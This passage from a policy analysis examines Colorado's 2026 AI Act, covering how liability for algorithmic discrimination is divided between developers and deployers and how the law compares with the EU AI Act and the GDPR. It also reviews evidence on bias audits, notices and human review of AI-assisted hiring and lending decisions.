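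The Colorado General Assembly removed a clause that would have extended the draft's health care exemption to organizations under Colorado's Health Care Availability Act, and it limited the exemption for health care providers to those operating from a location in the state. An out-of-state telehealth company must therefore follow rules that a Denver hospital does not. This fits the Colorado Hospital Association's request for extra safeguards where no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool. The legislature also kept health care entities subject to the section on liability for discrimination, whereas the draft exempted them from everything except the employment rules. But it added an exemption for medical devices that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration oversees.

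Decisions about "health-care services" are still covered, but the exemption excludes most of the organizations that make them. If the hospital in Obermeyer's study were in Colorado, it could still use a biased score to choose patients for extra care. It would have to give patients a general notice about advanced technologies, but the Act would not require the company that sold the score to give the hospital any documentation.

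## Who is liable when an automated decision discriminates

Developers and deployers could not agree in 2025 on which of them should pay when a system leads to unlawful discrimination. That dispute defeated Rodriguez's August bill. Privacy lawyer David Stauss said it also helped defeat the spring bill, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. The March draft divided responsibility by fault, and the legislature kept that division almost unchanged.

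### How courts can divide damages

When two businesses together cause one person's loss, joint and several liability lets that person collect all the damages from either business, and the one that pays can try to recover the other's share. Under allocation by relative fault, a judge or jury assigns each business a percentage of the fault, and the injured person can collect only that percentage of the damages from it. The difference matters most when one business can't pay, because the other must cover the unpaid share under joint and several liability, while the injured person bears it under allocation by fault.

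Indemnification is a promise to cover someone else's liability. A vendor might require its customers to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay over its software. The injured person can still collect from the vendor, but the customer bears the cost.

In Colorado, a defendant in a case about injury to a person or property ordinarily pays no more than its share of the damages, based on its percentage of fault, under *Colorado Revised Statutes Section 13-21-111.5*. The legislature adopted this rule in 1986 and a year later made an exception for defendants who consciously act together to commit a wrong, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*. In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), a case about environmental damage to a property, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the rule bars joint and several liability even for damage that the trial court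 had found indivisible.

It is less certain whether the statute covers discrimination claims. According to the article *Application of the Pro Rata Liability Statute*, it clearly applies to torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and not to ordinary contract claims, but it is unclear which claims between the two it covers. Rodriguez's proposal for joint liability would therefore have departed from Colorado's usual approach, but it may not have changed an existing rule for discrimination claims.

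### What each side feared

Developers feared being held liable for their customers' mistakes because they do not control how customers adapt the software. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Tell Your Senator to OPPOSE Harmful AI Liability Bill* (2025) added that developers lack the data to tell whether an employment decision is discriminatory. That objection is fair for a vendor that never learns who applied or who got the job, but weaker for one that processes the applications itself.

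Deployers feared paying for defects they could not see. Rodriguez said he favored joint and several liability because a deployer accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system it bought. But joint liability would have protected deployers only if the vendor could pay. If the vendor went bankrupt, a school district that had bought its software could have owed the vendor's share as well as its own.

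Claimants risked winning a judgment against a business that could not pay, such as a start-up that might close before the case ended. Titone thought large technology companies were resisting liability of any kind, and told colleagues that "they don't want to be responsible", according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### What the proposal makes developers and deployers answer for

Under the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's proposal, a rejected applicant would still have to sue under existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and prove that the decision was unlawful. The proposal would not create a new discrimination claim. If covered automated decision-making technology materially influenced the decision, the court would divide fault between the deployer and the developer.

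StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* contrasted the proposal with the 2024 Act, which it inaccurately described as placing blame on one party. The Act gave developers and deployers separate duties and had no rule for dividing damages between them.

Under the proposal, a developer is liable only if:

- the deployer used the system in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for"
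- the system materially influenced the decision that broke the law

The verbs are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. A vendor whose contract forbids using its product to screen job applicants could still be liable if its advertisements promoted that use. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon concluded in *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* that a developer's risk would depend on how it sells and markets its product.

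The word "manner" could cause disputes. Suppose a vendor advertises its score as one factor for recruiters to consider, and an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. The employer used the product for its advertised purpose, but the vendor could argue that it never intended an automatic cut-off. Rodriguez's August amendment would have covered this use if the vendor could reasonably have anticipated it. Neither the March draft nor the 2026 Act mentions uses that a developer should have anticipated.

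A developer also seems to keep this protection even if it never gave the deployer the required documents. The proposal makes compliance with the documentation duties a condition in two neighboring clauses, on deployers' liability and on contracts, but not in the protection itself. However, a developer that provided no instructions would have more trouble proving which uses it intended.

The proposal does not define "fault", which could be hard to measure in a discrimination case. Claimants in Colorado may rely on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Motive is irrelevant in such cases, as the law firm CDF Labor Law notes in *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), so a business can break the law without intending to. A jury would probably ask who chose the training data, who could have tested the system and who ignored warning signs.

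It is also unclear whether a vendor that is not the employer, landlord or lender can violate the state's discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly wrote that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case, and a claimant could argue that this settles the point. But the Act creates no new private right of action, so a vendor could argue that the claimant must first show that the discrimination law covers the vendor.

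### Whether a contract can shift the liability

Accounts of the March draft differ on whether developers and deployers could shift liability by contract. The Sum & Substance reported that the draft would not limit the enforceability of contract terms between them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that it would invalidate any promise to indemnify a party for liability arising from violations of the bill.

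The draft is closer to the law firm's account. It voids a contract provision to the extent that the provision protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in discrimination. A later clause says the ban does not affect other business terms, which is probably what The Sum & Substance was referring to. But the law firm's description is too broad, because the ban covers damages under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, not penalties for failing to send a notice.

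The 2026 Act keeps the ban and its three main limits:

- A developer can enforce a customer's promise to indemnify it for a use it did not intend, market or contract for, if it supplied the required documents.
- Businesses can still agree on other terms, such as price or access to test results.
- Either business can buy insurance and make claims on it.

The first exception may have little effect on damages, because the developer already owes none for such a use under the Act's liability rules. The exception could still help the developer recover its legal costs.

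The draft voided an indemnity clause only "to that extent", so a clause covering both discrimination and data breaches would still have applied to data breaches. The legislature omitted those words from the 2026 Act, which calls the provision "contrary to public policy and void". A business could therefore argue that the whole clause is void. Companies can avoid this problem by putting discrimination in a separate clause.

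The ban is also limited to damages under the Act's liability section, which deals with state anti-discrimination law. A vendor could still ask a customer to cover damages under federal law, although other legal rules might prevent that.

### A hiring case worth $100,000

Suppose Denise, who is 58, applies for an accounting job at a Denver company. The company uses a vendor's software to rank applicants, and its recruiter reads only the top 40 applications. The vendor trained the model mostly on recent graduates and never tested it for age bias. The company noticed that few applicants over 50 reached the recruiter but did nothing about it.

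Denise sues both businesses under state law and proves age discrimination. Her damages are $100,000, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor and 30% to the employer. The March draft and the 2026 Act should give the same results:

| Situation | Allocation by fault | Joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both businesses can pay | $70,000 from the vendor and $30,000 from the employer | $100,000 from either, which can recover the other's share |
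| The vendor is insolvent | $30,000 from the employer | $100,000 from the employer |
| The employer used the tool off-label | Probably $100,000 from the employer | $100,000 from the employer, or from the vendor if it is also liable |
| The employer promised to indemnify the vendor | $70,000 from the vendor and $30,000 from the employer, because the promise is void | $100,000 from either; the employer bears it all if the promise is valid |

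If the vendor is insolvent, Denise loses $70,000 under the proposal. Under joint and several liability, the employer would lose that amount instead, even though the jury assigned it less than a third of the fault. Either result is unfair to whoever bears the loss. The argument for putting it on the employer is that the employer chose the vendor and could have checked the vendor's finances or required insurance, whereas Denise had no say. But a small employer may be no better able than Denise to absorb the loss.

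Suppose the vendor had sold the software only for choosing training courses for existing staff, but the employer used it to reject applicants. Under the proposal, the vendor would owe nothing, and the employer would probably owe the full $100,000 because it chose to use the software that way. The employer could argue that the vendor's flawed model still caused most of the harm and that protecting the vendor should not increase the employer's share. If a court agreed, Denise would collect only $30,000. Rodriguez's August amendment would not have made the vendor jointly liable either, because the employer had not used the software for its intended or advertised purpose.

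Without the contract ban, the vendor could pay Denise $70,000 and then use an indemnity clause to recover the money from the employer, which would bear the whole $100,000. A vendor with many small customers could put such a clause in its standard contract. The ban also prevents a large employer from making a start-up vendor cover the employer's own $30,000.

### Who carries more risk than under the 2024 Act

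Developers face less risk from the attorney general, because the proposal removes the duty of reasonable care. Violations of the 2024 Act carried fines of up to $20,000 each, according to The Colorado Sun. But the proposal may increase developers' risk from private lawsuits, because a rejected applicant can ask for the developer's name and the developer can no longer use contracts to pass its share of the damages to customers. Large vendors that relied on such contracts have the most to lose.

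The proposal would probably benefit deployers overall. They would no longer have to prevent discrimination under a separate AI law, and in a lawsuit they could argue that the vendor is partly at fault. But they would bear the risk if they used a product for a purpose its developer did not sell it for.

Claimants could end up worse off than if Colorado had passed no AI law. The Colorado Chamber argued against joint liability on the grounds that current law already holds employers accountable for discrimination in hiring. If an employer is fully responsible for its hiring decisions whatever software it uses, Denise could collect all $100,000 from her employer without the new rule, but only $30,000 with it.

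Denise could argue that the employer remains liable for everything, because the Act preserves "existing rights or remedies" and its clause against joint and several liability makes an exception for whatever existing law permits. The employer would answer that the legislature wrote a specific rule for dividing fault, and courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one. Denise could also bring a federal discrimination claim, to which Colorado's division of fault does not apply.

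The law firm Goodwin suggests in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the liability rules may push businesses back toward the safeguards the legislature removed. This is plausible, because an employer that had tested the software and corrected problems could argue for a smaller share of the fault, and each percentage point is worth $1,000 in Denise's case. But if a test finds bias and the business does not act on it, claimants can use the result as evidence. Some companies will therefore prefer not to test, or will have their lawyers run the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential.

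### Whether claimants can prove the vendor's share

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how hard it can be to get evidence about a vendor's system. Workday sells hiring software, including a feature that measures how well an applicant's skills match a job. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Four people over 40 who joined the suit said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the court.

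Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court let the case continue because the applicants had adequately alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, the court preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, so other applicants in a similar position can join.

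Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part*, report that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She held that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in the regulated activity. A Colorado court would not have to follow this reasoning but could find it useful, since the 2026 Act also assigns the vendor its own share of liability.

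Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Lin allowed the claims. On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The applicants still have to prove that the tools discriminated.

To test Workday's software for bias, the applicants suing the company need to know who applied, how the software scored them and who was rejected. On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026) reports that some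 organizations the applicants had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday instead.

The applicants' lawyers caused part of the delay. Workday gave them a customer list on October 7, 2025, but they had not subpoenaed any third parties by the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed their progress. The judge said the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

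Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. She ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still keep the underlying data from the people suing it.

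The applicants did obtain one useful order, which required Workday to produce its federal reports and records on its workforce and hiring. Beeler issued it because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The documents may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they cover only Workday's own workforce and hiring, not the thousands of decisions its customers made.

Denise would have some advantages over Mobley. She applied to one company, which should have applicant records, and the 2026 Act still lets her sue the employer and vendor together. The employer would also have a reason to help prove the vendor's fault, because that would reduce its own share of the liability. But one employer's records may include too few older applicants to show a reliable pattern.

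The vendor's test results could be harder to get under the proposal than under the 2024 Act. Businesses would have written that law's impact assessments and descriptions of testing to comply with a statute, so they would have had more trouble keeping them confidential as legal advice. Beeler's ruling depended partly on Workday's statements that its tests were for legal advice rather than business use and it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

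Under the 2026 Act, testing is voluntary and a vendor can have its lawyers handle it. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to scoring data and bias-test results before signing a contract. Colorado's indemnity ban does not prevent such negotiation, but a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Denise and her employer may then both lack the test results they need to prove the vendor's 70% share.

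## Whether notice and appeal can replace European-style duties to prevent harm

An older job applicant could win an age discrimination lawsuit and still never get the job, because a court would act only after hiring software had ranked the application too low to be considered. The 2024 Act would have required the software's vendor and the employer to look for age bias beforehand. The March 2026 draft left it to applicants to notice a problem and ask for a review.

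Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes this as a choice between prescribing what companies must do and letting them manage their own risks and face liability afterwards. It suggests that large, cautious companies may prefer detailed rules because they make it clearer what a court will consider reasonable. Start-ups may prefer to risk a lawsuit rather than spend scarce money on compliance. These preferences help explain which businesses wanted which law, but they don't show which law would protect applicants better.

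### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and public benefits. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency duties, and most other software is subject to none.

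Suppose Denise's vendor sold its ranking tool in Berlin under the full rules. Before the sale, the vendor would have to examine its training data for bias, set up a process for managing risks, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person could oversee and override it. It would then have to carry out a formal check that the tool meets the requirements, called a conformity assessment, and register the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it would have to monitor the tool and report serious incidents. The employer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it.

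| Element | EU AI Act | 2024 Act | March draft and 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems with the main duties | Listed uses, and safety components of certain products | AI that makes decisions in eight areas or could alter them | Technology that materially influences decisions in seven areas |
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and others | None | None |
| Prior assessment | Vendor assesses the system before sale; some deployers assess its effect on fundamental rights | Deployer completes an impact assessment | None |
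| Ongoing risk management | Vendor manages risk for the system's whole life; deployer monitors its use | Deployer runs a risk program and checks yearly for discrimination | None, though vendors must announce material updates |
| Human oversight | During ordinary use | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |
| Notice | Deployer tells people that it is using the system | Deployer also describes the system and its purpose | Deployer gives a general notice, which can be a public posting |
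| Explanation | On request, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Automatic, with the principal reasons | Automatic within 30 days, covering the decision and the system's role |

The 2024 Act demanded more of private employers than European law does in one respect. The EU places most duties on the vendor, and a private employer there would not normally have to write an assessment of an AI tool's effect on fundamental rights. That duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Colorado would have required an impact assessment from any employer that did not qualify for the small-business exemption. Colorado businesses therefore had a stronger case than their European counterparts when they complained about having to assess software they had not built.

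Colorado's laws also reach some decisions that the EU list leaves out. Annex III does not mention private rentals, so Ana's tenant score would be high-risk in Europe only if it counted as an assessment of her creditworthiness. The EU list may be broader on employment. It covers promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers as well as hiring, while Future of Privacy Forum reads the 2026 Act as covering only hiring. That reading is open to doubt, because the Act counts employees as consumers and includes decisions about compensation.

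### What Colorado never copied

Neither Colorado's 2024 Act nor its 2026 Act adopted the EU's list of banned practices. European employers, for example, may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A Denver company could use software that guesses from a video interview how enthusiastic an applicant is. Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to assess the software for discrimination. Under the 2026 Act, it must notify the applicant if she is rejected because of the software.

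Nor did Colorado require conformity assessment. Even under the 2024 Act, vendors did not have to certify a product before selling it.

For hiring software, this difference is smaller than it sounds. Vendors of most Annex III systems assess their own products, as Denise's vendor would if it operated in Berlin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. The advantage of the European rule is that it sets specific requirements, including one on training data, and the vendor must sign a declaration that its product meets them. It is easier to prove that this declaration is false than to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care.

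### What the rewrite still shares with European law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. They must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

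Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome is similar to the explanation required by Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Both must describe the system's role in the decision. Colorado's deployers must send the notice within 30 days, without waiting for a request, while Article 86 sets no deadline. But Colorado's law does not clearly require the "main elements of the decision", as Article 86 does. If the attorney general adopts his proposed rule on principal reasons, Colorado's explanation will match the European one in content and be easier to obtain.

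Both rights can also fail if a company wrongly decides that its system isn't covered. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and public values, warns that a European operator can argue that its system is exempt from the high-risk category. If the operator is wrong but nobody checks, the rejected person gets no explanation. A Colorado business can similarly decide that its software did not materially influence a decision.

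The older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A business may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, has the person's explicit consent, or relies on a law that authorizes them. In the first two cases, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

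Colorado's proposal covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR but restricts them less. It includes decisions that a person makes with the help of a score, whereas Article 22 covers only fully automated ones. But the proposal never forbids an automated decision, and it lets a deployer refuse a human review that is not commercially reasonable, which Article 22 does not.

European judges have narrowed the gap in coverage. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, Ana's screening vendor might have made the decision, even though a leasing agent signed the letter. In 2025, the court considered the case of a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria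 had to explain which of her data it had used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Colorado's law gives Ana the right to know the categories and sources of her data but no clear right to learn how the vendor used them.

### Whether Colorado retreated

Commentators disagreed about how to describe the rewrite. Miller (2026), in *Colorado AI Act would be transformed by working group's proposed changes*, wrote that the draft could scale the law back into a "disclosure-driven framework". Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act*, described the bill that followed in similar terms, and Rawson of the Women's Foundation of Colorado called the new law a retreat.

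The headline of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) expresses the opposite view. The article summarizes *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI* (2026), in which the law firm Mintz says that Colorado "further refines" emerging rules on automated decisions. Mintz traces these rules from the GDPR to Virginia's 2021 privacy law and then to most other state privacy laws, which let people object to profiling in important decisions.

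The two camps compare the 2026 Act with different laws. It improves on an ordinary state privacy law by requiring notice, since a right to object is of little use to someone who does not know that a company is profiling her. But it removes all of the 2024 Act's duties to look for discrimination instead of refining them.

Mintz also argues that the new law covers more decisions than the old one. This is partly right, because the new law defines the technology more broadly. But the firm describes the two parts of the "materially influence" test as alternatives. The law joins them with "and", so the test is harder to meet than the firm suggests.

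It is fair to say that Colorado retreated from European-style duties to prevent harm, but it kept a narrower form of the rights people have after a decision. This moved the state away from the approach of the EU's AI Act while keeping it fairly close to that of the GDPR.

### Europe's postponement

The EU, like Colorado, had trouble starting its preventive rules. Its high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation came into force that delayed them until December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the December 2027 date covers systems used for employment, education and credit assessment, among others.

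The European Union's two main reasons were that technical standards were late and that so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. A vendor that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied, much as Colorado's 2024 Act gave businesses a presumption of reasonable care. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what counts as, say, good enough training data.

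The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Colorado had avoided part of this problem by accepting existing frameworks from NIST and ISO. Those frameworks describe how a company should organize its risk management, but they set no limit on the gap between older and younger applicants. A state that brought back preventive duties would still need someone to set that limit.

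The EU postponed its rules while Colorado repealed its own. The European Parliament said in *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the June vote, that the changes kept the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), who thinks the law regulates too much, likewise calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only gained more time.

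The delay may matter for longer than 16 months, though. The amended text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. If Denise's vendor sold its tool in Berlin in 2026 and didn't change the design, the preventive rules might never apply to it. A vendor that updates its model often will probably lose the exemption.

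The postponement also makes it unclear whether anyone can use Article 86, the right to an explanation, before December 2027. It covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most duties, but not the chapter that contains Article 86, which depends on that definition. If the Colorado rules take effect on schedule, Coloradans will have a statutory right to a notice 11 months before Europe's main preventive rules apply, although the court order in xAI's case may delay enforcement.

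### The models other states chose

Virginia came closest to following Colorado's 2024 model. Its legislature passed House Bill 2094, which set a higher threshold for coverage than Colorado's law and would have required risk management, impact assessments and reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, saying that it was too rigid for a fast-moving industry, that it would burden smaller firms and start-ups, and that existing laws already protected consumers.

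Texas legislators also began with a bill much like Colorado's, then replaced it with a narrower one. Their law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal result alone is not enough to prove that intent. The law would not have covered the hospital in Obermeyer's study, where nobody meant to disadvantage Black patients. Texas did copy one European idea that Colorado left out, a short list of banned practices that includes social scoring by government.

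Connecticut's senate passed a bill similar to Colorado's in 2024, but it died in the house after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2025, the state amended its privacy law instead. Since July 2026, people there have been able to question the result of profiling in an important decision and learn the reason for it, where feasible. If the decision concerned housing, they can also correct their data and have the business evaluate them again. The right to a new evaluation would help Ana, since Colorado does not require the landlord to run her corrected record through the system. Connecticut also requires businesses to assess the risks of such profiling, which Colorado no longer does. But its privacy law does not protect people as employees or job applicants, so it would not help Denise.

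The Future of Privacy Forum lists other states' failure to enact comparable laws among the reasons for Colorado's rewrite. Colorado's position as an outlier by the spring of 2026 explains why legislators found the 2024 model hard to defend, but it does not show whether the model would have worked, because no state ever put it into practice.

### Evidence on mandatory audits

New York City did put a preventive rule into practice, though only for hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not require it to stop using a tool that does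 badly. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

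The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because nobody outside a company could tell why it had not posted an audit. The city's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool did not count, or might be ignoring the law.

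The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

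New York's law required both audits and notices, and the students found even fewer notices than audits. Opponents of the 2024 Act could cite New York as proof that mandatory audits do not work, but the same reasoning would count against notices. The law's weakness was that employers decided for themselves whether it applied, and the 2026 Act also leaves that decision to businesses. The narrow standard in the attorney general's October draft would bring Colorado's test closer to New York's.

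New York's record is a poor guide to Colorado's 2024 Act in other respects. The Act covered any output that could alter a decision, so employers would have found it harder to claim that their tools fell outside it. It also required them to use reasonable care once they knew about a risk of discrimination, while a New York employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. But the Act did not require an independent auditor or a public report of the results, so outsiders would have found it harder to catch a business that complied carelessly.

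Tests can lead companies to fix their products. After finding the bias in the hospital algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its developer and changed it to predict a combination of patients' health and costs. Black patients had more untreated illness than white patients with the same score, and the change reduced that excess by 84%.

*Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 2019) found a similar effect from publicity. An earlier audit had named three companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women from photographs. When the researchers tested new versions about a year later, the error rates for those women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group.

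These cases show that developers can often reduce bias once somebody measures it, but not that a legal duty would produce equally good measurements. In both cases, independent researchers chose the tests and wanted to find problems. An employer filling in a yearly assessment has less reason to test thoroughly. Still, the 2026 Act does not require anyone to test for bias, so Colorado will depend on researchers getting access to the data or on companies testing voluntarily.

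### Evidence on notices

The first notice Colorado requires can be a link on an application page. Research on online contracts suggests that few people will open it. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. Someone applying for an apartment has more at stake than someone buying software, but she has little reason to read a notice if she can't rent the apartment without accepting the score.

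People will probably pay more attention to a notice that arrives after a rejection. American lenders have sent such notices for decades. Federal law requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute any errors. Colorado's proposal would apply similar rules to jobs and housing.

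Yet many credit reports still contain mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission described a large test in a 2012 report to Congress. Researchers recruited 1,001 people and helped them go through 2,968 of their own credit reports line by line. The results were:

- 262 people, or 26%, disputed at least one potentially important error.
- 206 people, or 21%, got a correction to at least one report.
- 129 people, or 13%, saw a credit score change as a result.
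- 52 people, or 5.2%, gained enough to move into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

Nearly four in five of the people who filed a dispute got something corrected, which is encouraging for Colorado's right to correct data. But these people already had the right to see and dispute their reports, and the errors remained until a researcher helped them. A right to correction seems to work well for people who use it, but many do not use it without help.

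The study doesn't measure the effect of notices, because it did not compare people who received them with people who did not. Credit reports might have contained even more errors without the notices. Credit reporting also has a few large bureaus with established dispute systems. The next lender sees a correction made at a bureau, but a correction in a Denver employer's own file may not help the applicant when applying for another job.

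Specific information seems to help people act. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman, describes a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who received emails saying they could see their credit score online went on to make fewer late payments than the others. This modestly supports the attorney general's proposal that deployers disclose a score that was a principal reason for a rejection. Disclosure would be less useful to Ana, who can't improve a score that counts eviction cases she won.

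Explanations are also only as accurate as the method that produces them. Complex models do not give reasons for their decisions, so lenders use separate software to work out which factors mattered most. FinRegLab, a research group, tested several of these tools with researchers from Stanford University. Some reliably identified features that drove a model's rejections, but no tool did best on every test. A Colorado employer using such a tool could therefore send a clear notice that gives the wrong reasons without knowing it.

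Even an accurate notice would have the limit that Ana faced, because one borrower's file does not show how the formula treats others.

### Evidence on human review

Colorado's last safeguard is a person who can overrule the software. Several experiments have tested whether people do this when the software is biased.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for jobs in 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw small groups of candidates that included equally qualified white and nonwhite men. The researchers signaled race through details such as names. Some participants had no AI advice, while others saw recommendations the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

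Participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favored either group, participants favored it too. When the bias was severe, their choices matched the recommendations about 90% of the time. They corrected for severe bias a little more than for moderate bias, but not nearly enough to cancel it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

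*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's research center, found much the same among 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one the researchers had designed to be fair. This is also a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on human oversight during ordinary use.

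These experiments apply most directly to an employer's first decision. They suggest that Colorado was right to cover software even when a recruiter makes the final decision, and they are evidence against the exemption the industry wants for decisions that a person reviews. They apply less well to a review after a complaint, because the participants had no applicant telling them that something was wrong, no new evidence and little time. A reviewer in Colorado must consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

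Professionals with good independent information can be better at catching an algorithm's errors. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see an algorithm's risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault.

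A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022), estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners had heard the callers' accounts, could look up other records, and knew what the algorithm tended to miss. This supports Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence. But the screeners made such decisions all day, and a landlord's reviewer who handles only a few a year may not do as well.

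Human review also helps only people who ask for it. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health program for older Americans, patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to approve care in advance. The health policy group KFF found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals, so appeals led to a better result for nearly 10% of all denials.

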